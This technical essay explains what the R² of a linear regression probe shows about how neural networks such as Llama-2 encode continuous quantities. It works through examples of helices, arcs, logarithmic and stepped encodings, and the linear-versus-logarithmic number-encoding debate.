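# What the R² of a linear probe shows about how a neural network encodes a continuous quantity

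## How a regression probe works and which claims are built on it

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a fragment of a word). In Meta's largest Llama-2 language model, each activation has 8,192 entries, with no labels to show what they represent. A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a quantity from these activations, such as the latitude of a city or the year a person died. Researchers fit the probe to examples whose true values they already know, without changing the network. If the probe predicts the quantity well for inputs it wasn't fitted on, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the quantity, and often that it does so linearly.

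The word "linearly" covers several different statements. The usual score, R², is good evidence for some of them and very little evidence for others.

### Fitting and scoring the probe

Take n inputs with activations of d entries each. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix A and the true values as a vector y, after subtracting the mean from both. The probe predicts each value as a weighted sum of the entries of the activation, so the full set of predictions is Aw. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Most studies choose it by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. The solution is

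ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares. The penalty matters because the entries of an activation overlap heavily. When one entry is an exact combination of others, AᵀA has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors predict equally well. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, describes the remedy, which is to choose among them on some ground other than accuracy. Ridge regression favours small weights.

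This procedure does not require the true relation to be a straight line. Shalizi derives the best linear predictor from variances and covariances alone, without assuming any shape for the relation, and calls the decision to fit a line "a choice, not a hypothesis". The regression still returns weights when the relation is curved, and its predictions may still be excellent.

With thousands of weights, a probe can also fit accidents of its training data. Researchers therefore set some of the data aside and score the probe on that held-out part:

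R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the true values)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) points out that predictions worse than the mean give a negative score. The square root of 1 − R² is the root-mean-square error as a fraction of the target's standard deviation. This fraction falls slowly as R² rises, and is still 32% at an R² of 0.9 and 10% at 0.99.

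Some studies instead report the correlation between predictions and true values, which is more lenient because it ignores errors of scale and offset. The two measures can differ greatly. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes to read the positions of people and animals from a vision network's activations, then applied those probes to matching scenes in another drawing style. The correlation averaged 0.65, but R² fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the new style.

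### Space and time in Llama-2

The standard example for continuous quantities is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which studies models that are now several generations old. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of names, three of places and three of people, works or events with a date. They ran each name through Llama-2 and saved the activation at its last token, at every layer. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so the last token is the first position at which the whole name is available. They then fitted a ridge probe for each layer and tuned λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on most of the training data and checking on the rest.

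The held-out scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each of the models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Names | Target | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
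| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

What counts as held out depends on how the researcher splits the data. For songs, films and books, Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by the same creator on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could date a held-out Stephen King novel using the other King novels in its training set. They did the same for New York locations in the same complex, such as a university campus.

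Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were generally higher for larger models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) refitted the probes on Llama-2-7B and obtained similar scores of 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed many smaller models on the world dataset, including the BERT and GPT-2 families, and found that R² rose steadily with model size. Researchers still use the method routinely. For example, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports the test R² of ridge probes for the magnitude of numbers.

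The idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space was already popular in 2023, but Gurnee and Tegmark observed that the supporting results were "almost always for binary or categorical features", a gap their study filled. Modell likewise describes early work on concepts that are either present or absent, followed by work on time, space, colour and number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that one theoretical argument for linear representations had a similar restriction, because it assumed that language depends on hidden binary variables.

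The restriction to binary concepts matters because a yes/no concept has only two average activations, one for yes and one for no, and any two points lie on a straight line. A date has many possible values, so its average activations could follow a line, an arc or a staircase, and evidence about binary concepts cannot show which. That left the R² scores as the main evidence that continuous quantities were also encoded linearly.

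### Six claims that one score can suggest

At least six statements get drawn from a high R², often in the same paragraph:

- Presence: the activations carry information about the quantity in some form.
- Linear readability: a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the quantity.
- Straightness: as the quantity increases, the average activation moves along a straight line.
- Even spacing: equal steps in the quantity move the average activation by equal distances.
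- Dominance: the quantity accounts for much of the variation among activations.
- Use: the network's own later computation depends on the information that the probe reads out.

A high held-out R² shows that information about the quantity is present in the network's activations and can be read out linearly, at least for inputs like those in the test. Presence alone is a modest finding, because the input itself may already reveal the quantity. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets from counts of short character sequences in the place names, without a language model, and reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. The 70B model's probe scores far higher on the world dataset. On the New York City dataset, its R² of 0.36 falls inside the 95% interval around Garg's figure (0.29 to 0.37), so that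 score is not evidence of a city map beyond what the borough names and numbers in the strings supply.

Straightness and even spacing are properties of the representation manifold, the curve that the average activation traces as the quantity varies. Neither implies the other. Numbers placed along a straight line by their logarithms are unevenly spaced, since 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. Points at equal intervals along a spiral staircase are evenly spaced, but the path through them is curved. A simple readout also doesn't guarantee a simple curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language-model representation in which a few directions dominate a family of linear readouts, even though the activations lie on a highly curved manifold.

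A probe leaves so much open because it predicts the quantity from the activations. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) calls this decoding and distinguishes it from encoding, a regression from the quantity to the activations, which answers a different question. Straightness, even spacing and dominance are properties of the encoding, because they describe how the activations change with the quantity. Dominance is measured by the reverse R², the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the quantity explains. It can be tiny even when the ordinary R² is nearly perfect. In one network that *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) analyses, a probe predicts a variable with R² close to 1, although the variable explains no more than about 10% of the activation variance.

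A high R² is even weaker evidence that the network uses the quantity. R² is often called "variance explained", which invites a causal reading. Shalizi's earlier essay *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) mocks this reading with a curve that predicts daily deaths in Chicago from the calendar date alone. The curve has an R² of about a third, although the date does not cause the deaths. Gurnee and Tegmark state that accurate decoding does not imply that the model uses what the probe decodes, and they looked for evidence of use in individual neurons and interventions.

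Gurnee and Tegmark were less strict about geometry. They write in the abstract that language models learn linear representations of space and time, but in the body, after comparing linear with nonlinear probes, they write that space and time are represented linearly "or at the very least are linearly decodable". Linear decodability means only that a linear probe can recover the values; the representation itself need not be straight. Gurnee and Tegmark were aware of part of this problem, and tested their probes on whole countries and decades held out of the training data. But the study became known for the stronger claim, and for its conclusion that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model".

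Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) made the same inference with less hesitation in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They found that linear probes recovered spatial relations such as "above" and "left" almost perfectly from Llama-3.2 activations, and did as well as nonlinear probes. They inferred that the information is linearly encoded, and wrote that linear probes recover the structure of a representation as well as detecting its presence. Their argument also draws on angles between directions and on steering experiments, which are different kinds of evidence. Kutluozen and colleagues regard inferring from a high probe score alone that a variable is represented as the field's standard methodology, and consider it too permissive.

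### How the range of the target moves the score

Even as a measure of readability, R² needs care, because it measures a probe's errors relative to the variance of the dataset. Suppose a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. If the dates are spread uniformly over 1950 to 2020, their variance is 70²/12, or about 408, so R² is 1 − 100/408, or about 0.76. If the dates are spread uniformly over 3,000 years, their variance is 750,000, and the same errors give an R² of about 0.9999, even though the probe is no more accurate.

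When the relation really is linear, Y = aX plus noise, Shalizi gives R² as a²Var(X) / (a²Var(X) + Var(noise)). If the relation and the noise stay fixed, R² can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how widely X varies.

In real data, errors also tend to grow with the range, so accuracy can differ greatly between datasets with similar scores. Llama-2-7B scored 0.785 on historical figures and 0.788 on songs, films and books. The works were released within a 70-year window, so the standard deviation of their release dates is at most 35 years, and the root-mean-square error was therefore at most about 16 years. For historical figures, whose deaths span nearly 2,800 years, Barenholtz's reproduction had a median error of 95 years.

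The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between the R² scores for the world (0.91) and New York City (0.36). On a large subset of the world dataset, Barenholtz's Llama-2-7B probe reached an R² of about 0.9 for latitude and longitude, with a median error of roughly 760 kilometres. Errors of that size would place a New York landmark in Ohio or the Atlantic, and would give an R² far below zero on the city dataset. The New York probe's errors must be much smaller in kilometres, but its R² is lower because R² measures improvement over a constant guess at the middle of the city, which is also only a few kilometres off. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the low New York score to the obscurity of the places, which may well be right, but part of the gap would remain even if the model located every landmark on Earth with equal precision.

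Shalizi's essay recommends judging predictions by their root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the target. A probe study that reported this error in years or kilometres alongside R² would avoid most of these confusions.

Pooling data over a wider range can also raise R² even when the line fits badly. Shalizi simulated a variable that follows the square root of X with a little noise and fitted straight lines to three samples. R² was 0.92 for X between 0 and 1, 0.70 for a narrow cluster around 0.5, and 0.77 for X between 2 and 3. A single line fitted to all three samples together had an R² of 0.96, though it did not approximate the curve well anywhere.

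## What a perfect linear fit fixes and what it leaves free

If a linear probe predicted every value exactly, even on unlimited data, that would fix only one coordinate of each activation, the one along the probe's weight vector. In the largest Llama-2 model, the other 8,191 coordinates could take any values.

### R² depends only on covariances

Let h be the activation for a randomly chosen input and y the true value of the target. The matrix Σ holds the covariance between every pair of entries in h, and the vector c holds the covariance between each entry and y. With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, the best weights are

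w = Σ⁻¹c

The predictions then have variance wᵀΣw, which simplifies to cᵀΣ⁻¹c. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so Var(y) is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors. R² is the predictions' share of that total:

R² = cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(y)

R² depends only on Σ, c and Var(y), so it can be the same whether the activations follow a line, a spiral or a string of separate clusters as y increases.

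### Stretching and shearing the activations leaves R² unchanged

An affine map multiplies every activation by a matrix M and then adds a fixed vector. Suppose M has an inverse, so that the map loses no information. The covariances with y become Mc, and the covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ. Putting these into the formula gives

(Mc)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mc) = cᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹M⁻¹Mc = cᵀΣ⁻¹c

so R² does not change. The new probe simply compensates for the map. If the map shrinks one entry to a thousandth of its size, the probe gives that entry a weight a thousand times larger and makes the same predictions as before.

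Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such maps keep straight lines straight and preserve the dimension of subspaces, but change angles and lengths. A map can make two perpendicular directions almost parallel, or stretch a round cloud of points into a long, thin one. It can also turn a circle into a long ellipse, which bends sharply at its ends and hardly at all along its sides. Equal steps around the circle then become unequal steps around the ellipse. Since R² is the same before and after, it cannot by itself reveal angles, distances, spacing or the amount of curvature.

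*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes transformations of activations that leave decoding accuracy unchanged but alter the similarity matrix, which lists the inner products between the activations for different inputs. The new set of activations need not be a rotation of the old one.

The full invariance holds only without a ridge penalty. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that shifts and rotations still don't affect accuracy when there is a penalty.

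In some parts of a network the invariance is an advantage, because the coordinates there are arbitrary. A transformer's attention mechanism compares vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged. In ordinary dot-product attention, this changes the angles between keys but not the function the network computes. The angles therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network has, whereas the unregularized R² of a probe on the keys is the same for all of them. This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs from which researchers usually take activations, because the change doesn't affect that sum.

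An affine map cannot bend a straight line, however. Showing that a perfect fit is compatible with a curved encoding takes a different argument.

### One coordinate out of thousands

Suppose that w·h + b = y for every input. Any activation splits into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The part along w is (w·h)w/|w|², and the perfect fit means that w·h = y − b. So

h = (y − b)w/|w|² + u, where w·u = 0

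The only condition the fit places on u is that it is perpendicular to w. The same probe still predicts y exactly if we replace each input's u with any other vector perpendicular to w. So u could be constant or random, it could depend on other properties of the input, or it could vary along hundreds of dimensions as y increases.

The representation manifold follows by averaging over all inputs with the same y:

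average activation at y = (y − b)w/|w|² + average of u at y

As y increases, the first term moves along a straight line at constant speed. The manifold is straight only if the average of u at each value of y is also a linear function of y, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it is. Modell treats an activation as a point on the manifold plus contributions from everything else in the input. u contains all of the manifold's bends and most of those other contributions.

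When the fit is perfect, all activations with the same y lie on one flat slice of the space, perpendicular to w, and equal steps in y correspond to equally spaced slices. Two activations with values y₁ and y₂ must therefore be at least |y₁ − y₂|/|w| apart, but they can be much further apart. The manifold also cannot cross itself or close into a loop, because different values of y lie on different slices.

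In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues showed that two representations can have different shapes even when linear probes decode both almost perfectly. They generated inputs from two hidden numbers, the coordinates of a point in a square, and passed them through two networks with the same architecture. One network had random weights, and the other had been trained to report the two numbers, with a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024 features, linear probes recovered the position almost perfectly from both. They then plotted the activations along three axes, the two decoded numbers and the direction of greatest variance among those the probe ignored. The trained network's activations lay on a flat sheet, while the random network's formed a saddle.

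### A helix with an R² of 1

A three-dimensional example allows exact calculation. Take a helix with a height of 1, a radius of 1 and ten turns, and let the target be the height:

h = (cos 20πy, sin 20πy, y), with y spread evenly between 0 and 1

The probe w = (0, 0, 1) returns the third entry, which is the height, so R² is 1. The circular motion in the first two entries is the free part u. It depends entirely on y, but the probe gives it zero weight.

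The reverse R² is far lower, at about 0.08. The cosine and sine each have a variance of 1/2 and the height has a variance of 1/12, for a total of about 1.083. A linear function of y explains all of the height's variance (0.083), very little of the sine's (about 0.003) and none of the cosine's. The explained variance is therefore about 0.086 out of 1.083.

Distances in this space are a poor guide to differences in the target. The curve is about 63 units long, but its two ends are only 1 unit apart. The point at height 0 is therefore closer to the top of the helix than to the point at height 0.05, which is half a turn away and 2 units from it.

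Because of the affine invariance, rescaling the helix's height leaves the ordinary R² at 1, but it changes the reverse R². Making the height entry 100 times larger turns the helix into a long, nearly straight wire and raises the reverse R² to 0.999. Making it 100 times smaller collapses the ten turns almost into a flat circle and lowers the reverse R² to 0.003.

A low reverse R² does not show that the activations form a helix either, because it too depends only on covariances. It equals |c|² divided by the product of Var(y) and the total variance of the activations, where c is the vector of covariances between the activations and y. If random noise with the same variances and covariances replaced the circular motion, both scores would stay the same, but the average activation at each y would follow a straight line.

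The curved manifold in *The Shape of Beliefs* is a milder version of this geometry. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model inferred the distribution's mean. Despite the curve, a linear classifier on the last layer could distinguish nine means between 300 and 700 with 99% accuracy. The curve mattered when the researchers moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700. This edit should have centred the model's predictions on 500 and kept their original spread, but the straight path left the curve and the spread became much too large.

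### The probe direction need not be the encoding direction

Even when the average activation moves along a straight line as y changes, the probe can point in a different direction. Consider activations with two entries, h = (y + n, n), where n is zero-mean noise independent of y. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers y exactly, so the probe direction is (1, −1). But the average activation for a given y is (y, 0), so it moves along (1, 0) as y changes, 45 degrees away from the probe direction.

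The second entry is unrelated to y, yet the probe gives it as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of y, the first entry alone gives an R² of 0.1 and the second alone gives 0, but the two together give 1. The angle between the probe direction and the encoding direction can also be much larger than 45 degrees. If the second entry is n/10, the probe has to point along (1, −10), which is 84 degrees from the encoding direction.

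Brain researchers met this problem well before it came up for language models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), with almost the same example: one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. They distinguish between a filter, the weights used to extract a signal from the sensors, and a pattern, which records how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. A filter has to suppress noise as well as amplify the signal, so a large weight doesn't show that the sensor picks up the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

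They also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern points along Σw, which for an unregularized least-squares probe equals c, the covariance of each entry with the target. In the example above, c is (Var(y), 0), which correctly points along the first entry only. The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but activations rarely meet that condition.

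Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distracting source 60%. The weights of an unregularized classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern, and the weights of regularized classifiers had correlations of 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, all the correlations were at least 0.96. The raw weights were also consistently large in one corner of the sensor grid where the signal was absent.

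The regression from the quantity to the activations, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls an encoding probe, gives the same direction directly. Its slope is a = c/Var(y). Multiplying it by the probe's weights gives a neat identity:

w·a = cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(y) = R²

So R² is the dot product of the probe's weight vector w and the encoding slope. A perfect fit requires this product to be 1, but the two vectors need not be parallel, since a long w can make up for poor alignment, as (1, −10) does above.

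Even the pattern only summarizes a curved encoding. The slope for the helix is (0, −0.19, 1), which is 11 degrees from the probe direction and doesn't show the ten turns. At any point on the helix, the activation moves at about 89 degrees to the probe direction as the quantity changes.

Filters and patterns also differ in language models, although the evidence so far mostly concerns yes/no distinctions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions to separate two classes of activation. It then compared the two least similar versions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 0.99 for the pattern and for the difference between the two class averages, so the weights varied more with the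 questions in the training set.

The distinction matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests a series of directions that runs from a noise-cancelling classifier to the difference between class averages. It tests each direction in three language models, both as a probe and as a steering vector, and holds the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. Curvature of the encoding can't explain this gap, since both concepts are binary. For sentiment, though, an intermediate direction was 27–56% more effective for steering than the difference between averages. This advantage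 shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object in principle to adding a probe's weights to an activation, calling it a "basic type mismatch". A probe turns activations into numbers, while a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues show the difference by changing coordinates. Under an affine map with matrix M, a displacement v becomes Mv, but a probe's weights w become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w.

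The angle between the probe direction and the encoding direction therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. In the example above, subtracting the second entry from the first changes the activations from (y + n, n) to (y, n), and the probe direction and the encoding direction are now both (1, 0). R² is 1 both before and after the change. A reported cosine between a probe and a steering vector is thus meaningful only if there is a reason to treat the network's own coordinates as the right ones.

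### What the fit does establish

A high R² in the population shows that the target is close to a linear function of the activations, for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. It also fixes how noisy the readout is. The probe's output consists of a part proportional to y and a remainder uncorrelated with y. Measured from the mean, the first part is R² times y, so its variance is R⁴Var(y). The output's total variance is R²Var(y), which leaves R²(1 − R²)Var(y) for the remainder. Dividing one by the other gives

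signal-to-noise ratio = R² / (1 − R²)

No other linear readout of the same activations has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. An R² of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, 0.9 to 9, and 0.99 to 99. The 70B Llama-2 model's scores correspond to a ratio of about 10 for world places and about 0.56 for New York City, where there is more noise than signal.

The fit also shows that the network could easily use the quantity. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so one placed directly after the activations could apply the same weights as the probe. Harvey and colleagues write that linear decoding in neuroscience rests on the same premise, with w standing for the strengths of the synapses onto a downstream neuron. They add that strong synapses take resources to build and maintain, and that the downstream neuron may have noise of its own, which the unregularized R² doesn't take into account.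 In the flattened version of the helix, a later layer would need a weight of 100 to recover the height at its original scale. If that layer could use only small weights and added a fixed amount of noise to its output, the height would be much harder to read from the flattened helix than from the original, even though R² is 1 for both.

The restriction to inputs like those in the sample also matters, because Σ and c depend on the dataset as well as the network. The probe (1, −1) works only when both entries contain the same noise. If the two entries have independent noise on a new set of inputs, each with nine times the variance of y as before, the probe's error is the difference between the two noises, which has 18 times the variance of y. R² then falls from 1 to −17, even though the average activation for each value of y is unchanged.

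## Curved, compressed and stepped encodings that still score well

A linear probe can reach an R² of 1 on a helix when the target is the helix's height, because height is one of its coordinates. Many curved encodings have no coordinate that matches the target, so a linear probe can only approximate it, though often well enough to give an R² that most papers would report as strong. The calculations below estimate this R² for a uniformly distributed target and activations that contain only the encoding.

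### Arcs, logarithms and staircases

Suppose a network encodes an angle between 0° and 180° as a point on a half circle. Let φ be the angle measured from the middle of the arc, in radians, so that it runs from −π/2 to π/2. The activation is h = (sin φ, cos φ). The cosine is the same on both sides of the middle, so its covariance with φ is zero and the probe gives it no weight. For the sine,

Cov(φ, sin φ) = 2/π, Var(sin φ) = 1/2, Var(φ) = π²/12

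R² = (2/π)² / (1/2 × π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

By the end of the half circle, the activation is moving opposite to its starting direction, and the probe still scores 0.986. The score falls only when the curve starts to close. For a full circle, with the angle running from 0° to 360°, the same calculation gives an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61.

In a logarithmic encoding, which is straight but unevenly spaced, the activation moves along a line in proportion to log x. R² is then the squared correlation between x and log x, which depends on the range. For x between 0 and 1, −ln x has an exponential distribution with a variance of 1, and its covariance with x has a size of 1/4, so

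R² = (1/4)² / (1 × 1/12) = 0.75

even though the activations run off to infinity as x approaches zero. For x between 1 and 10, R² is 0.93. If the largest value is only twice the smallest, it is 0.99.

A staircase encoding has K steps of equal width, and every value within a step produces the same activation. The probe can do no better than predict the middle of the step. Its errors then have a uniform distribution over 1/K of the range, so their variance is 1/K² of the target's variance:

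R² = 1 − 1/K²

An encoding with ten steps gives an R² of 0.99, and the steps don't have to be in order. If the ten activations are in general position, which takes at least nine dimensions, a linear readout can assign each of them any value. Ten clusters scattered at random in that many dimensions therefore also score 0.99.

For works released evenly between 1950 and 2020, a linear probe on a network that encoded only the decade would have an R² of 1 − 1/49, or 0.98. If the network encoded only three periods of about 23 years each, the R² would be 0.89. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the 70B Llama-2 model scored 0.885 for songs, films and books. From that score alone, we can't tell whether the encoding has three perfect steps or is smooth but noisy.

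| Encoding | R² | Average residual, plotted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 0.999 | very shallow S-shaped wave |
| Half circle | 0.986 | S-shaped wave, largest at the ends |
| Three quarters of a circle | 0.90 | larger S-shaped wave |
| Full circle, cut open | 0.61 | errors of half the range at the cut |
| Logarithm, 1 to 2 | 0.99 | shallow bow |
| Logarithm, 1 to 10 | 0.93 | bow |
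| Logarithm, 1 to 1,000 | 0.77 | deep bow |
| Logarithm, down to 0 | 0.75 | deep bow, unbounded near 0 |
| Three steps | 0.89 | three sawteeth |
| Ten steps | 0.99 | ten sawteeth |

### Reading the residuals

A residual is the true value minus the prediction. R² is computed from the sum of the squared residuals, which discards their pattern. Plotting the average residual at each true value shows that pattern.

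On the half circle, the typical error is only 6°, but the errors are systematic. The prediction is 17° too high at 0°, 7° too low near 52°, correct at 90°, 7° too high near 128° and 17° too low at 180°. On the full circle, the prediction rises only over the middle half of the range and falls over the rest. The probe predicts 180° for both 0° and 360° because they are the same point on the circle.

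For a logarithmic encoding of values from 1 to 10, the residuals form a bow instead of an S. The probe's predictions are 2.1 too low at 1, 0.8 too high near 4.3 and 1.3 too low at 10. For a staircase encoding, the residuals form a sawtooth, climbing steadily across each step and dropping at the boundary. With ten steps, the teeth are only a tenth of the range high, so they are hard to see in the usual plot of predictions against true values but obvious in a residual plot.

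Noise makes a least-squares probe predict values closer to the mean, so the residuals slope upwards against the target even when the encoding is perfectly straight. The slope is exactly 1 − R², which is 0.64 for Llama-2's New York probe, where R² is 0.36. Only bends and jumps around this sloping line are evidence against a straight encoding.

A residual plot without bends or jumps shows much less. It shows only that the average activation advances evenly along the probe direction, which least squares chose to make the errors small. The helix is curved, yet its residuals are zero everywhere. A residual plot can therefore reveal some curved or unevenly spaced encodings, but it cannot establish that an encoding is straight or evenly spaced.

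### Are numbers encoded linearly or logarithmically?

Numbers are the best-studied continuous quantity in language models, but papers seem to disagree about whether models encode them linearly. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models 9,000 addition problems and fitted ridge probes to the activations at the numbers. The probes' R² was high at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units had no clear advantage, so the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear, or nearly so.

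AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reported logarithmic spacing instead. They used prompts that led the model to repeat a number drawn from one of several groups around successive powers of ten. They projected the activations onto their first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and fitted a constant ratio β to the growth of the gaps between successive groups. Spacing by value would make each gap about ten times the last (β = 10), while logarithmic spacing would make all the gaps equal (β = 1). Their estimates ran from 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 for a small Llama-3.2 model, with 1.05 for Mistral-7B.

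When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares, a supervised method that uses the true values to choose a direction, β rose from 0.83 to 2.62 for Llama-2-7B and to about 15, with a large uncertainty, for Mistral-7B. The chosen layers also differed slightly. Partial least squares and principal component analysis measure different coordinates of the same activations, and the supervised method favours coordinates that track the value. AlQuabeh and colleagues instead say that the supervised method distorts the true spacing, but the first principal component may not show the true spacing either, since it held only 31–60% of the variance.

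AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the geometry is logarithmic, while Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes succeed. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) proposes that both findings hold because a smooth logarithmic curve is close enough to straight over short stretches for linear probes to succeed.

Cacioli's own measurements don't depend on a probe. They use 26 magnitudes between 1 and 1,000, each placed in five sentences, and average the activations over the sentences. That gives 325 pairwise distances at each layer, which Cacioli fitted with two competing formulas:

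distance = a + b|n₁ − n₂| (linear)

distance = a + b|log n₁ − log n₂| (logarithmic)

At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 and the linear formula 0.14 to 0.32. The linear formula did not fit best at any of the 16 layers that Cacioli chose in advance, in either of the two main models. The logarithmic formula also fit better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, but its R² was lower, reaching at most 0.54 in the middle layers.

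### Testing the reconciliation

The proposed explanation doesn't fit what Zhu and colleagues did. Cacioli says they found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but they fitted every probe to log₂(x), for numerical stability, because their numbers ranged from two digits to ten. Although their title refers to the value of numbers, they showed that the *logarithm* of the value is linearly readable. This result already agrees with a logarithmic encoding, so there is little to reconcile.

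Local straightness also could not have produced a high score over such a range. Their dataset has 1,000 problems for each length from two to ten digits, and a linear probe reading the raw value from a single logarithmic coordinate would have an R² of about 0.30. Local straightness does raise the score over narrow ranges, such as years of birth in the twentieth century, where logarithmic and linear scales are almost indistinguishable. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggested it earlier as an explanation for the results of studies that cover such narrow ranges.

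A linear probe cannot determine whether a network spaces numbers linearly or logarithmically. If the activations moved along the curve (x, log x), one probe could recover x and another log x, both with an R² of 1. Comparing R² for the two targets shows which is easier to read linearly, but gives little information about how far apart the numbers lie in activation space.

Cacioli's distances are better evidence on that point. They clearly rule out even spacing for this set of numbers, but they don't show that the spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression would produce similar rank correlations, and that the comparison left out piecewise-linear alternatives. A linear probe in the same study scored 1.0 at every layer, but only because it had 4,096 weights to fit 26 averages.

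A good overall fit on mostly round numbers is also weak evidence against repeating patterns. Of the 16 magnitudes above 10, all except the number 15 end in zero. If a network placed numbers partly by their last digit, the round numbers would share a last-digit component, and the distances between them would not reveal it. Cacioli had planned to test for repeating patterns only if the smooth formulas fitted badly, and did not run the test because they fitted well enough.

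### Steps at digit boundaries

Logarithmic encodings are easy to confuse with staircases, because the number of digits in a numeral is itself a stepped version of its logarithm. In Zhu and colleagues' dataset, the variance of log₁₀(x) between digit lengths is 6.67 and the variance within a length is only about 0.065. An encoding that contained nothing but the number of digits would therefore score

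R² = 6.67 / (6.67 + 0.065) ≈ 0.99

Something close to this happens in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, where the predictions form horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 the bands are gone and the predictions lie close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate. They also fitted probes to random numbers of the same length as the real ones. The probes for the real numbers did better, so the activations encode more than length.

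Because the dataset covers a wide range, R² can be high even when the predictions are imprecise. An R² of 0.9999 would leave a typical error of 6% in the number itself. At every layer, R² was high, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to control for length by replacing the numbers with random strings of letters. In Llama-2-7B, the numbers had a much higher rank correlation than the letters (0.97 against 0.45). But in Pythia-2.8B, the letters came close to the numbers in both rank correlation (0.89 against 0.94) and β (0.53 against 0.54), so string length alone could produce most of what looks like a compressed number line in that model.

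In a follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested for steps directly by comparing two predictions of the distances between six models' hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20. One used only the logarithmic distance, and the other added a fixed jump for pairs on either side of the boundary between 9 and 10. Adding the jump gave a better match at every designated layer of every model, and crossing the boundary accounted for 5–27% of the variance in distance beyond what the logarithm explained.

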